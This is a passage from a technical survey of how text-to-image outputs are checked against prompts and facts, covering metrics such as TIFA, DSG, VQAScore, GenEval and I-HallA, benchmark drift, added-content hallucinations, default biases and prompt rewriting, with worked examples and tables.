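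This is nearly the same as the entailment model of Yarom and colleagues, but it works with ordinary VLMs, without special training for the task. Unlike CLIP, a VLM processes the image and the text together, so it can check for a horse that is eating, not just for a horse and some grass. Lin and colleagues also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can influence how the model represents the image.

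When every method used CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore matched both images to their captions in 46.0 per cent of Winoground items, compared with 16.0 for TIFA and 9.8 for DSG. The VQAScore paper attributes the lower scores to the questions that TIFA and DSG generate. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG's questions included "is the someone talking angrily?", which makes little sense without the rest of the sentence. Splitting a prompt into questions can therefore lose information about who does what, which CLIPScore also misses.

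The same paper introduced GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from graphic designers who use image generators in their work. It covers basic skills, such as attributes and spatial relations, and advanced ones, such as counting, comparison and negation. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used VQAScore to choose the best of several images generated from one prompt. Choosing from three images improved human ratings, and choosing from nine improved them considerably.

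### One prompt, three scores

Suppose the prompt is "three green cups to the left of a teapot", and the generator draws three green cups on the left of a table but no teapot. GenEval could not check this prompt because "teapot" is not one of the MSCOCO object classes. The table shows how TIFA and DSG might score the image, using questions and answers invented for this example.

| Requirement | TIFA's questions (expected answers) | TIFA's points | DSG's question | DSG's points |
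|---|---|---|---|---|
| cups | Are there cups? (yes) What are the green objects? (cups) | 2 of 2 | Are there cups? | 1 |
| three | Are there three cups? (yes) How many cups are there? (three) | 2 of 2 | Are there three cups? | 1 |
| green | Are the cups green? (yes) What colour are the cups? (green) | 2 of 2 | Are the cups green? | 1 |
| teapot | Is there a teapot? (yes) What is to the right of the cups? (teapot) | 0 of 2 | Is there a teapot? | 0 |
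| left of | Are the cups to the left of the teapot? (yes) Are they to its left or its right? (left) | 2 of 2 | Are the cups to the left of the teapot? | 0 |

TIFA's score is 8/10, or 0.8, and DSG's is 3/5, or 0.6. They differ over the last row. The VLM answers that the cups are to the left of a teapot that does not exist, presumably because the cups are on the left of the picture. TIFA counts this answer as correct, but DSG does not, because the question depends on there being a teapot. VQAScore might be 0.15, since the VLM can detect that the image as a whole does not fit the prompt. With a cut-off of 0.5, only VQAScore would flag the image, but it would not show what is wrong.

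Suppose the generator draws the teapot but adds a fourth cup. The image fails both of TIFA's questions about the number, so its TIFA score is again 0.8, and its DSG score is also 0.8. Its VQAScore could now be as high as 0.75 if the VLM detects green cups to the left of a teapot but miscounts them. The image would then pass a cut-off of 0.5 on all three scores.

The average scores from TIFA and DSG are therefore a poor way to judge whether a single image contains an error. It is better to flag the image if it fails any question. Both methods would then flag both images, and the failed questions would point to the teapot in the first and the number of cups in the second. This rule would also produce more false alarms, because one wrong answer from the VLM is enough to flag a correct image.

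### What a list of requirements loses

TIFA's filter removes questions that the prompt does not answer, but it cannot restore a requirement for which GPT-3 never wrote a question. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *GenEval 2* that such omissions become a problem as prompts combine more requirements. In DSG's original tests, its questions covered every requirement that experts had listed for 30 prompts, and 92.2 per cent of the questions matched one of those requirements. One of the unmatched questions, for the prompt "a group of giraffes are gathered together in their enclosure", was about whether the enclosure belongs to the giraffes, which no image can show. Omitted requirements are worse for detection than invented ones, because an invented requirement causes a false alarm that a user can recognise by reading the question, while nothing in the list of questions shows that a requirement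 is missing.

**Negation** doesn't fit easily into a list of things to find. DSG gives a point only for the answer "yes", so a prompt for a street with "no people" has to become a question such as "are there no people?" VLMs are bad at such questions. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested judges that split a prompt into parts and found that their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, fell by up to 18.8 points when negations were phrased as negations. It also cites evidence that CLIP-type models perform close to chance on captions with a negation. The obvious fix is to ask "are there people?" and expect "no", which is how *SpaceVLM* (2025) has a VLM check for presence or absence.

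Generators have trouble with negation too. *SpaceVLM* attributes this partly to the CLIP text encoders that many of them use, which often lead them to draw the excluded object. According to *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), generators rarely reverse the meaning of a negation, but often fail to leave out what the prompt excludes. On GenAI-Bench, Qiao and colleagues report a negation score of 0.492 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.491 for the much newer Infinity-8B, while the score on basic skills rose from 0.677 to 0.917. The benchmark is usually scored automatically with VQAScore, so scoring errors could partly explain the lack of progress on negation.

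Words like "every" cause a related problem. If the prompt is "every cup on the shelf is green" and the image shows five green cups and a white one, a VLM may well answer "yes" to "are the cups green?" A single question that contains the whole prompt keeps the word "every", but the VLM still has to take it into account. On the Winoground items with such words, VQAScore matched both pairs in 73.3 per cent of cases when it used CLIP-FlanT5 and in none when it used another VLM, InstructBLIP. CLIPScore also matched none.

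When a request is vague or stylistic, it may be unclear whether the image meets it. Real users' prompts are full of words such as "delicate", "sharp" and "lifelike". Cho and colleagues found that the VLMs of 2023 agreed with people on fewer than a quarter of the questions about style, but people also disagreed with one another about whether a picture was "highly detailed". Judging other requests takes knowledge that most people lack, such as what makes an image "8k". The idea of an unmet requirement is clear only where people can agree on what would meet it. Benchmarks tend to avoid this problem; Qiao and colleagues, for example, removed prompts with subjective or non-visual content from theirs.

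Long prompts make several of these problems worse. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, or pieces of words, so CLIPScore ignores the rest of the prompt. A list of questions can be any length, but if the score is an average, as in VQ2, one failure in a long list lowers it only slightly. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, addresses this by weighting the questions. It instructs the question writer to put the main requirement into a single question with a weight of 12 to 16, and to give all questions about image quality a total weight of 1 to 3. An image that fails the main requirement then cannot score well by meeting minor ones. However, if the main requirement has several parts, the answer does not show which part failed.

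### How GenEval drifted

GenEval's results matched human judgments well in 2023, and developers kept using it to report progress on new generators, often gains of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues checked whether its results were still accurate. They generated images for all 553 prompts with eight generators and had three people judge each image, collecting more than 23,000 annotations. The table shows some of the results as percentages, with the generators listed roughly in order of release.

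| Generator | Correct according to GenEval | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval also ranked Bagel above Gemini, although people clearly preferred Gemini's results. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The object detector stayed the same, but the images grew less like the MSCOCO photographs it was trained on. In one case it labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird, probably because the toothbrushes in its training photographs are mostly in bathrooms or in people's hands, while birds are often in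 the sky.

Drift is especially harmful when GenEval is used as a detector. GenEval rejected 24.6 per cent of Gemini's images, but people rejected only 6.9 per cent. Even if GenEval caught every real error, at most about 28 per cent of its rejections would be correct. An audit in *EPIC* (2026), a method for improving how generators follow prompts, suggests that the figure can be lower. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected and found that 190 met the prompt, so only 16 per cent of those rejections were correct. The audit used a model rather than a person and did not cover images that GenEval had accepted.

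GenEval also had little room left to measure improvement. Many generators now work from prompts that a language model has rewritten with more detail. With rewriting, people judged between 94.8 and 96.7 per cent of the images from Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to be correct. *RAISE* (2026), which refines images repeatedly against a list of requirements, reached 94 per cent on GenEval's own scoring, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini with rewriting. Some of this lead may come from producing objects that an object detector can recognise easily, because *RAISE* uses vision tools to check its images as it refines them.

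### What replaced it

Kamath and colleagues' GenEval 2 keeps GenEval's templates but makes the prompts longer. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "Three green cups to the left of a teapot" has five atoms. Half of the 40 object types are not in MSCOCO, and the counts go up to seven.

People judged that the best generator in the study, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3 per cent of the atoms right but got every atom right in only 35.8 per cent of the prompts. The second figure is far below the scores above 90 per cent on the old benchmark, mostly because a single wrong atom makes the whole prompt count as a failure. If every atom had an independent 85.3 per cent chance of being right, a prompt with three atoms would succeed 62 per cent of the time and one with ten atoms 20 per cent. The average over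 all the prompt lengths would be 38 per cent. But some kinds of atom failed more often than others. Without rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image drew 99 per cent of the requested objects but got only 60 per cent of the positions right.

To score the images automatically, Kamath and colleagues combined TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. Their method, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per atom and records the probability $p_i$ that the VLM gives to the expected answer. It has two versions, which use the arithmetic and the geometric mean:

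$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i \right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean estimates what fraction of the atoms are right, and the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is. Suppose the VLM is given the image of the cups without a teapot and assigns probabilities of 0.95 to the cups, 0.90 to their number, 0.95 to their colour, 0.05 to the teapot and 0.60 to the position. The arithmetic mean is 0.69, but the geometric mean is 0.48 because the low probability for the teapot pulls it down more.

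Using the VLM Qwen3-VL and tested against human verdicts on whole prompts, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three VLMs released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore worked well on images from generators older than the VLM and increasingly badly on those from newer ones. Soft-TIFA seemed to decline less, possibly because small questions about unfamiliar images are easier to answer than large ones. Replacing an object detector with a VLM therefore doesn't end drift, and Kamath and colleagues expect that their own method could drift too.

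These results seem to contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who found a single question far better than a list. The source of the questions probably explains much of the difference. GenEval 2 takes its questions from the same templates as its prompts, so none is missing, repeated or nonsensical. When a language model wrote the questions, as in the original TIFA, the list was still slightly worse than the single question. The choice of VLM also matters. With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better than Soft-TIFA, at 91.2 against 90.6. Lists thus have an advantage when the questions are right, but the prompts people write have no templates from which to take those questions.

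Papers from 2026 measure agreement with the prompt in different ways. *EPIC* relies mainly on GenEval 2 and treats the original GenEval as a secondary test. *DynEval* (2026) assesses image quality and prompt agreement together, and targets failures that existing automatic methods miss or score inconsistently. Qiao and colleagues found that T2I-CompBench, another benchmark from 2023, hardly separated three versions of Infinity on its complex prompts, with scores between 0.513 and 0.524. Their own 411 prompts each combine about four skills, such as a colour, an action and a position, and a VLM marks each skill out of ten and gives a short reason. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still reports GenEval scores from the original object detector, alongside a newer test in which two recent VLMs answer questions that depend on one another, as in DSG.

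## The view that a hallucination is content added beyond the prompt

Kasaei and Rohban, in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, use the word "hallucination" only for content that a model adds beyond the prompt. If the prompt asks for an apple, an added orange is a hallucination, but a missing apple is a failure of alignment with the prompt. An image can therefore meet every requirement of its prompt and still contain a hallucination. They want the word to mean what it broadly means for language models, which is content that comes from a model's prior knowledge or biases rather than its input.

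They call prompt checks a lower bound because these checks establish only the minimum that an image should contain. An upper bound would limit what else it may contain. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- An object hallucination is an object outside the set that the prompt specifies. If the prompt specifies the objects $O$ and the image contains a non-empty set $O'$ with $O' \cap O = \emptyset$, then $O'$ is an object hallucination. "A bowl of apples" might produce apples and oranges, and "a horse" might consistently produce a horse with a rider.
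- An attribute hallucination is a property that the prompt does not imply. "A doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, white, tiered one.
- A relation hallucination is a relation between objects that the prompt does not entail. "A man and a dog" may consistently produce a man walking a dog on a leash.

The first definition is stricter than the other two because it makes no exception for what the prompt implies. Taken literally, it counts the table under the bowl as a hallucination. The definitions apply to a single image, but most of the examples concern what a generator draws "consistently" or "always", and one picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias. The paper is a short position statement with no detector or data, so it leaves open how to measure either an addition in one image or a pattern across many.

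### Two differences between a text and an image

Captions do not raise this problem, and set notation shows why. Let $T$ be the claims in the text and $V$ the facts visible in the image. For the text "a bowl with three red apples" and an image of two red apples and an orange,

$$T = \{\text{a bowl, apples, three of them, red}\}$$

$$V = \{\text{a bowl, apples, two of them, red, an orange, a wooden table, light from the left}, \dots\}$$

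$T \setminus V$ ("T minus V") contains the claims that the image does not support, here the number three, and $V \setminus T$ contains the visible facts that are not in the text, such as the orange, the table and the light.

| Difference | If the text is a caption | If the image is generated |
|---|---|---|
| $T \setminus V$: in the text but not in the image | invention | omission (an unmet requirement) |
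| $V \setminus T$: in the image but not in the text | omission, usually harmless | possible invention (added content) |

An invention is something in the output that is not in its reference. A detector has to look for inventions in $T \setminus V$ for captioning, where the output is the text, and in $V \setminus T$ for generation, where the output is the image.

These two differences are very unequal in size. $T$ is short. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, captions contain 4.2 claims on average and prompts contain 3.8, so a program can check them all. $V$ is open-ended, since the table has a grain, the grain runs in some direction, and one of the apples casts a shadow across it. Checking each claim in $T$ finds the inventions in a caption but only the omissions in a generated image. Yang and colleagues define hallucination in a generated image by $V \setminus T$ but compute $T \setminus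 V$.

A prompt check detects some additions. If the prompt specifies a red cup and the generator draws a green one, "red" is in $T \setminus V$ and "green" is in $V \setminus T$, so either difference reveals the error. The check misses only additions that replace nothing in the prompt, such as an orange beside three correct apples.

A detector could make $V$ manageable by checking only for likely additions. POPE's adversarial questions do this for VLMs, as they are about objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph. Questions such as "is there an orange?" would also work on a generated image, but they would miss any addition that nobody had thought to ask about.

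### Describing the image and subtracting the prompt

Another approach is to describe the image without reference to the prompt and then remove everything that the prompt accounts for. Qin, Cheng and colleagues, in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a scene graph as the description. Their program works as follows:

1. GroundedSAM, an object detector that also outlines what it finds, locates the salient objects in the image.
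2. The VLM BLIP-2 receives a cropped picture of each object and answers questions about its colour, shape and texture.
3. BLIP-2 also names the relations between pairs of objects. For spatial relations, the program compares the coordinates of their boxes instead.
4. A language model answers questions about the prompt, using only the resulting graph.

Because the first three steps do not depend on the prompt's wording, the graph can contain objects that are not in the prompt. Qin and colleagues noticed many of these. For example, a generator prompted for a table tends to add chairs and cutlery.

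They tested the program on 12,000 images that three versions of Stable Diffusion generated from 1,000 prompts. Human raters scored each image from 1 to 7. A perfect match received 7, and an image with objects that the prompt did not mention received 6. Images with wrong attributes received 5 or 4, those with missing objects or wrong relations received 3 or 2, and unintelligible or off-topic images received 1. An extra object was the mildest fault on the scale, and extra copies of a requested object did not count as a fault.

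The program was much better at finding missing objects (F1 between 76 and 81, depending on the language model) than extra ones (between 33 and 45). Qin and colleagues nevertheless describe it as particularly accurate on extra objects, a claim these scores do not support.

Disagreement among human raters may explain part of the program's poor performance. Qin and colleagues list criteria for unreasonable extra objects among their contributions, but they also report that their raters reached no consensus on which extra objects were acceptable and which were disruptive, so they offer only a qualitative analysis of this question. An object detector can find the chairs around a table, but someone still has to decide whether they are an error, and a detector cannot score well against labels on which people disagree.

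An ordinary caption could replace the scene graph. When Qin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images from each generator, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.26 to between 0.16 and 0.21, depending on the captioning model. They attribute the drop to details that the captions left out, even when the instructions asked for detail. The test measured agreement on whole images, not on extra objects, but omissions would affect both. An omission that is harmless in an ordinary caption could hide an object that the generator added. The captioning model may also invent an object, which would then be wrongly attributed to the generator.

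### Defaults that no single image reveals

A doctor's gender requires a different method, because almost any picture of a doctor has to show a person of some apparent gender. If a generator drew men and women equally often, ten doctors would all be men about once in a thousand tries ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). Ten male doctors are strong evidence of a default, even though a detector could mark nothing in any of the images as wrong.

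Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, turned this reasoning into a score. For a concept such as "cookie", a language model writes three prompts with a familiar setting and three with an odd one, such as a volcano crater, and leaves the cookie's shape open in all six. The generator draws 100 images from each prompt, and GPT-4o answers the question "What is the shape of the cookie?" for every image. If $p_v$ is the share of images with the answer $v$, and $k$ is the number of possible answers, the score is the normalised entropy

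$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v}{\log_2 k}$$

The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Suppose 95 out of 100 generated doctors are men and 5 are women. With two possible answers, $\log_2 k$ is 1, so

$$\hat{H} = -(0.95 \log_2 0.95 + 0.05 \log_2 0.05) \approx 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29$$

With 60 men and 40 women the score would be 0.97, so it falls steeply only when one answer dominates.

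Rassin and colleagues measured 12 generators, none newer than 2024, using 60,000 images from each. No generator averaged more than 0.64, and the newer ones mostly scored lower than the older ones. FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.47, but it scored 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" because it always drew a white princess in a dress and a tiara. In one of their examples of a default, 98 per cent of the cookies were round.

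A low score does not necessarily indicate a fault, because the formula gives its highest score to an even spread over every possible shape, and most real cookies are round. The score also describes the generator as a whole, so it can't identify which of the 95 images of male doctors to reject. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* defines attribute hallucination in a way that flags every image. Because "a doctor" implies no gender, all 100 images contain an attribute hallucination, including the five that show women.

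A user can often override a generator's default by adding one word to the prompt. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, compared what generators draw when the prompt leaves an attribute open with what they draw when the prompt specifies it. One older model drew refrigerators with little variety in colour by default, but produced various colours on request. Larger models were better at producing a requested attribute but less varied without a request. For one model whose training data they could examine, variety in the default images correlated with variety in the training images at 0.85, which fits the idea that unrequested content comes from what the model learned in training.

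In extreme cases, the default is unrelated to the prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) analysed more than 750,000 Midjourney images and found closely similar images from many unrelated prompts. Such images can appear when a prompt contains a term unknown to the model. Comparing one with its own prompt would show a mismatch, but identifying it as a default requires comparing it with images from other prompts.

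### Details that every image must settle

The definitions in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* have a problem that sampling does not solve: no image can contain only what its prompt states. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits much visual information. They call some of this information "unmarked defaults" and consider it potentially unbounded. People rarely mention that a person is wearing clothes, how a carpet's surface looks or where the light comes from. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which concerns how generators fill in such details, adds age, hair colour, the number of people and the time of day.

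Other details are implied by the prompt but not stated in it. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife or some other tool, and "a man counting money in a car" requires banknotes from some country and a steering wheel on one side or the other. A detector that flagged everything in $V \setminus T$ would flag every image, often for details whose absence the user would have noticed.

Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways for a generator to handle such gaps. The first is "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", in which the image is as vague as the text, for example through a blurred background, a figure facing away from the viewer or a stick figure. Such an image could come close to avoiding attribute hallucination as defined here, but few people who ask for a picture of a doctor want a stick figure. The second is "ambiguity in, diversity out", in which the system produces a set of images covering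 the possible readings of the prompt. If every doctor in the set is a man, the set as a whole is at fault, and a score such as GRADE's could detect this. Hutchinson and colleagues consider the second approach more practical for systems that can return several images.

Variety can be an unwanted addition. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) acknowledged that some of the images were inaccurate or offensive.

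The generator could have left out the orange, but not the doctor's gender. A narrower definition of added content might therefore include only what the generator could have omitted without replacing it. The orange, the horse's rider and the dog's leash would count. Gender, viewpoint and the direction of the light would not, and only sampling could show whether the generator has a bias about them. This test is easier to apply to a single image, but it does not settle every case. For example, chairs around a table are also easy to omit, but many people would find the table odd without them.

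### Things a prompt mentions but does not request

Subtracting the prompt from a description of the image assumes that anything the prompt mentions belongs in the picture. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, studied prompts for which this is false. When they gave Gemini the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", it drew a coach with a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. The tiger is added content because the prompt uses "tiger" only as a comparison, but a program that crossed out every object named in the prompt would miss it.

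Huang and colleagues call this over-realization and identify four situations in which it occurs. The prompt may negate the object, place it in someone's thoughts, use it in a comparison or hide it from view, as with a message on the back of a whiteboard. On their 698 prompts, eight generators over-realized the object in 41 to 73 per cent of images. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers kept a handwritten prompt only if Gemini had failed on it at least once in three attempts. But the problem was also common with 397 prompts from real users, which they selected by wording alone, with rates from 28 per cent for comparisons to 80 per cent for hidden objects. Claude Opus 5 labelled the images, and its labels agreed substantially with human ones (kappa 0.70).

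To check that the word was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced it with a blank and generated the images again. The object then appeared in at most 9 per cent of images for any generator and type of prompt. A detector could test other additions in the same way, but it would need access to the generator and many more images. For example, if oranges still appeared after someone removed "apples" from "a bowl of apples", the word "bowl" would seem to be responsible.

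Using automatic scores to choose between images can make the problem worse, because the faulty image often scores higher. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same prompt and generator, one with over-realization and one without. The image with over-realization scored higher in 64 to 66 per cent of pairs on CLIPScore and two scores that predict human preferences.

### When the system rewrites the prompt

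The discussion so far has treated the prompt as a single text, but many systems rewrite it before generating an image. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the main language model "will automatically revise your prompt". The guide's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and adds a "warm, heartwarming style".

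The image can now be checked against either the user's prompt or the revised prompt. The heartwarming style is added content compared with the user's prompt, but the revised prompt requires it. Conversely, an image with the scarf on the cat fits one reading of the user's prompt but contradicts the revised prompt.

Let $T_u$ be the claims in the user's prompt and $T_r$ those in the revised one. The content that the user did not specify then has two parts:

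$$V \setminus T_u = \big((V \cap T_r) \setminus T_u\big) \cup \big(V \setminus (T_u \cup T_r)\big)$$

The first part, like the heartwarming style, came from the rewriting. The second part, which might be a pond behind the animals, came from the generator alone. The original prompt is the right reference for a user who wants to know whether the image matches the request. A developer needs both the original and the rewritten prompt, because a better generator will not remove an addition that the rewriter made.

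The revised prompt is not always available. OpenAI's tool returns it, and so did DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure service, where customers could not turn the rewriting off. Huang and colleagues could obtain Ideogram's internal revisions but not those of GPT-Image-1.5 or Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). For those two systems, an outsider can measure the total added content but cannot tell how much came from rewriting the prompt and how much from generating the image.

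Rewriting a prompt can introduce errors or remove them. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) says that many rewriters add redundant or hallucinated details that drift from the user's intent. *Maestro* (2025) reports that a language model sometimes "fixes" a fantastical request as if it were illogical, so its system checks each revision against the user's original words. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Ideogram's rewriter eliminated 58 per cent of over-realizations and Qwen-Image's rewriter eliminated 21 per cent. Ideogram's often dropped the word that caused the error, while Qwen's tended to state that the object should be absent, which helped much less. For objects hidden from view, Qwen's rewriter worsened the results of all five generators tested with it.

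### References that contain more than a prompt

Image restoration offers a cleaner test of how hard it is to detect an addition that does not contradict the input. In restoration, a model reconstructs a sharp image from a degraded one, such as a brain scan from a low-field MRI machine. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, distinguish two kinds of error. Let $x$ be the true image, $\hat{x}$ the restored one and $\mathcal{A}$ the process that degrades an image. Then

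$$\text{intrinsic: } \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}) \neq \mathcal{A}(x), \qquad \text{extrinsic: } \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}) = \mathcal{A}(x) \text{ but } \hat{x} \neq x$$

For example, if the degradation replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, a true pair of 10 and 20 becomes 15. A restored pair of 20 and 20 contradicts the input because it averages 20. A restored pair of 5 and 25 is just as wrong, but it averages 15, so comparing it with the input doesn't reveal the error.

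Kim and colleagues inserted intrinsic and extrinsic errors into restorations of 1,450 brain images and trained a detector that received only the restored image and the degraded input. Its AUROC was 91 for intrinsic errors and 77 for extrinsic ones. It was 73 on real outputs from three restoration models, where the researchers did not separate the two kinds of error.

Extrinsic errors are probably harder to detect in generated images too, since an orange that is compatible with the prompt leaves no contradiction to detect. The size of the gap does not carry over, partly because the errors in that comparison were artificial. A scan also depicts a real brain, so an extrinsic error is definitely an error and a detector can learn what brains usually look like, whereas a prompt for a bowl of apples has no single correct picture. Even for scans, two experts who marked hallucinated regions in 50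 images agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.30.

More of the output can be checked if the user supplies pictures along with the prompt. In the task that *VIGIL* covers, the user provides photographs of one or two objects, such as a sofa and an armchair, and a photograph of the room in which to place them. If $R$ is everything visible in those photographs, the unexplained content shrinks from $V \setminus T$ to $V \setminus (T \cup R)$. The wall colour, the windows and the texture of the sofa can now be checked against the photographs, and a vase that was not in the original room can be found by comparing the output with the photograph of the room.

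VIGIL matches each object in the result to its photograph by comparing embeddings, and a VLM then looks for changes. For the background, it masks the inserted objects and compares what remains with the original room. The VLM has to ignore new shadows and small changes in lighting, since a realistically inserted sofa will cause both. A separate check looks for unwanted objects in the foreground.

People found errors in 1,024 of the benchmark's 1,269 images, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. VIGIL's macro-F1, an average over five types of error, ranged from 30 to 51 depending on the kind of product. Extra reference material thus makes a check possible, but the check remains difficult. Small details such as the text on licence plates caused many of the misses. The results do not show how well VIGIL finds additions, because they group unwanted objects with misplaced ones.

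Even without reference photographs, a user can limit additions in the prompt. One prompt in the VIGIL benchmark ends with "no unrelated objects". An unrelated vase would then violate the prompt, and a question based on the prompt could check for it, but the detector would still have to determine which objects are unrelated.

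## The view that images must also agree with the world

A user might ask for "Roman cavalry in the time of Julius Caesar" and get an image of armoured riders with their feet in stirrups. The image has everything the prompt mentions, and stirrups are a normal part of riding equipment. But they reached Europe centuries after Caesar, so a pupil who sees the picture in a history lesson learns something false. A diagram can also show every organ the prompt lists but put the liver on the wrong side of the body.

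Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, use "image hallucination" for errors of this kind, in which a generated image fails to reflect the facts. They give two reasons why checks based on the prompt miss these errors. First, the prompt often doesn't state the relevant fact. For "a molecule of methane", TIFA checks whether the image shows a molecule, so one with three hydrogen atoms instead of four passes. Second, the same words can describe many different pictures. In their example, "Comb-pattern pottery BCE 8000", the real pots are brown and conical with diagonal lines, but generators drew other pots with other patterns, many of which a person could fairly describe as comb-like.

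### How I-HallA turns textbooks into questions

Lim and colleagues took their facts from three science textbooks and two history textbooks. Ten graduate students chose 100 prompts from each subject, mostly figure captions, and kept the figure that went with each. Five generators then produced ten images per prompt. For each prompt, the students picked the image from each generator with the most obvious factual error. This gave 200 textbook images and 1,000 generated ones.

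Next, GPT-4o received each prompt with the textbook image and, separately, with DALL-E 3's image. It labeled each image as factual or not and explained the label, five times per image. The students discarded the explanations for wrong labels and merged the rest into one account of the facts. For methane, the account describes a carbon atom with four hydrogen atoms around it in a tetrahedron.

GPT-4o wrote five multiple-choice questions from each account, such as how many hydrogen atoms are connected to the central atom. Each question has five options, the last being "None of the above". The students revised the questions and removed anything that a picture cannot show. To score an image, GPT-4o answers the five questions based on the image. The I-HallA score is the share of correct answers, as in TIFA.

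DALL-E 3's image of a methane molecule scored 0.2 because its atoms were evenly spaced around the centre but the other four answers were wrong. The table shows the average scores and the share of images with all five answers right.

| Images | Science, average | History, average | Science, all five right | History, all five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.353 | 0.535 | 3.3% | 11.0% |
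| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.533 | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.336 | 0.540 | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| Textbooks | 0.856 | 0.873 | 51.7% | 53.3% |

The students chose the worst of ten images, so the generators' scores are not typical of their output. DALL-E 3 may also have had a slight disadvantage, since some of the questions were based on explanations of its mistakes.

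The last row is the most useful for judging I-HallA as a detector. A user who flagged every image with at least one wrong answer would catch 77 per cent of DALL-E 3's science images and 87 per cent of its history images, but would also flag nearly half of the textbook figures. With equal numbers of textbook and DALL-E 3 images, only 62 per cent of the flagged science images would be faulty. Lim and colleagues attribute the imperfect textbook scores to noise in the questions or to the limits of the VLM. Other VLMs did worse. With InstructBLIP as the judge, the history textbook images scored lower than every generator's history images.

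Even so, the questions seem to help. When GPT-4o was asked only whether an image was factual, it was wrong at least four times out of five on 36 of DALL-E 3's 100 history images, but on only 4 of the 100 textbook images. Most of its errors were accepting false images as factual.

### What the correlation of 0.95 measures

Lim and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's I-HallA scores and people's. The correlation is across ten images, rather than across the five generators. Four of the images came from textbooks, three from DALL-E 3 and three from Stable Diffusion XL. For each image, 53 people answered the same five questions as GPT-4o.

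Ten images are also few. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 over ten items runs from about 0.8 to 0.99. The mixture of images makes a high value easier to reach, too. Suppose GPT-4o and the participants agreed only that the four textbook images were better than the six generated ones, and ranked the images within each group at random. The average rank within the two groups would be 8.5 and 3.5, and the expected correlation would be the share of the variance in ranks that lies between the groups:

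$$\frac{0.4\,(8.5 - 5.5)^2 + 0.6\,(3.5 - 5.5)^2}{(10^2 - 1)/12} = \frac{6.0}{8.25} \approx 0.73$$

A correlation of 0.95 is clearly better than that, but much of it could come from telling textbook figures from bad drawings.

The participants also did not check facts. They did not see the prompts, and the instructions allowed them to look up words in a dictionary but not to search for further knowledge. One question was how the stars are arranged on a flag. A participant could answer it correctly from the picture even if no country ever flew that flag. The result is evidence that GPT-4o reads such pictures much as people do. Whether the five questions cover the facts that matter depends on the students who revised them.

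### Three other ways to supply the facts

Every benchmark of this kind has to give its judge the right answer, and *T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) does so with a photograph. Its 1,600 concepts are specific things, such as a Bombay cat or the Leaning Tower of Pisa, with few or no narrower kinds beneath them in BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary. The 3,000 prompts have three levels. First-level prompts only name a concept, second-level prompts add an action, attribute or scene, such as a basset hound chasing a ball, and third-level prompts combine several concepts. GPT-4o compares the generated image with the photograph and scores shape, colour, texture and fine details as 0 or 1 each. Further questions cover the action and how well the concepts fit together.

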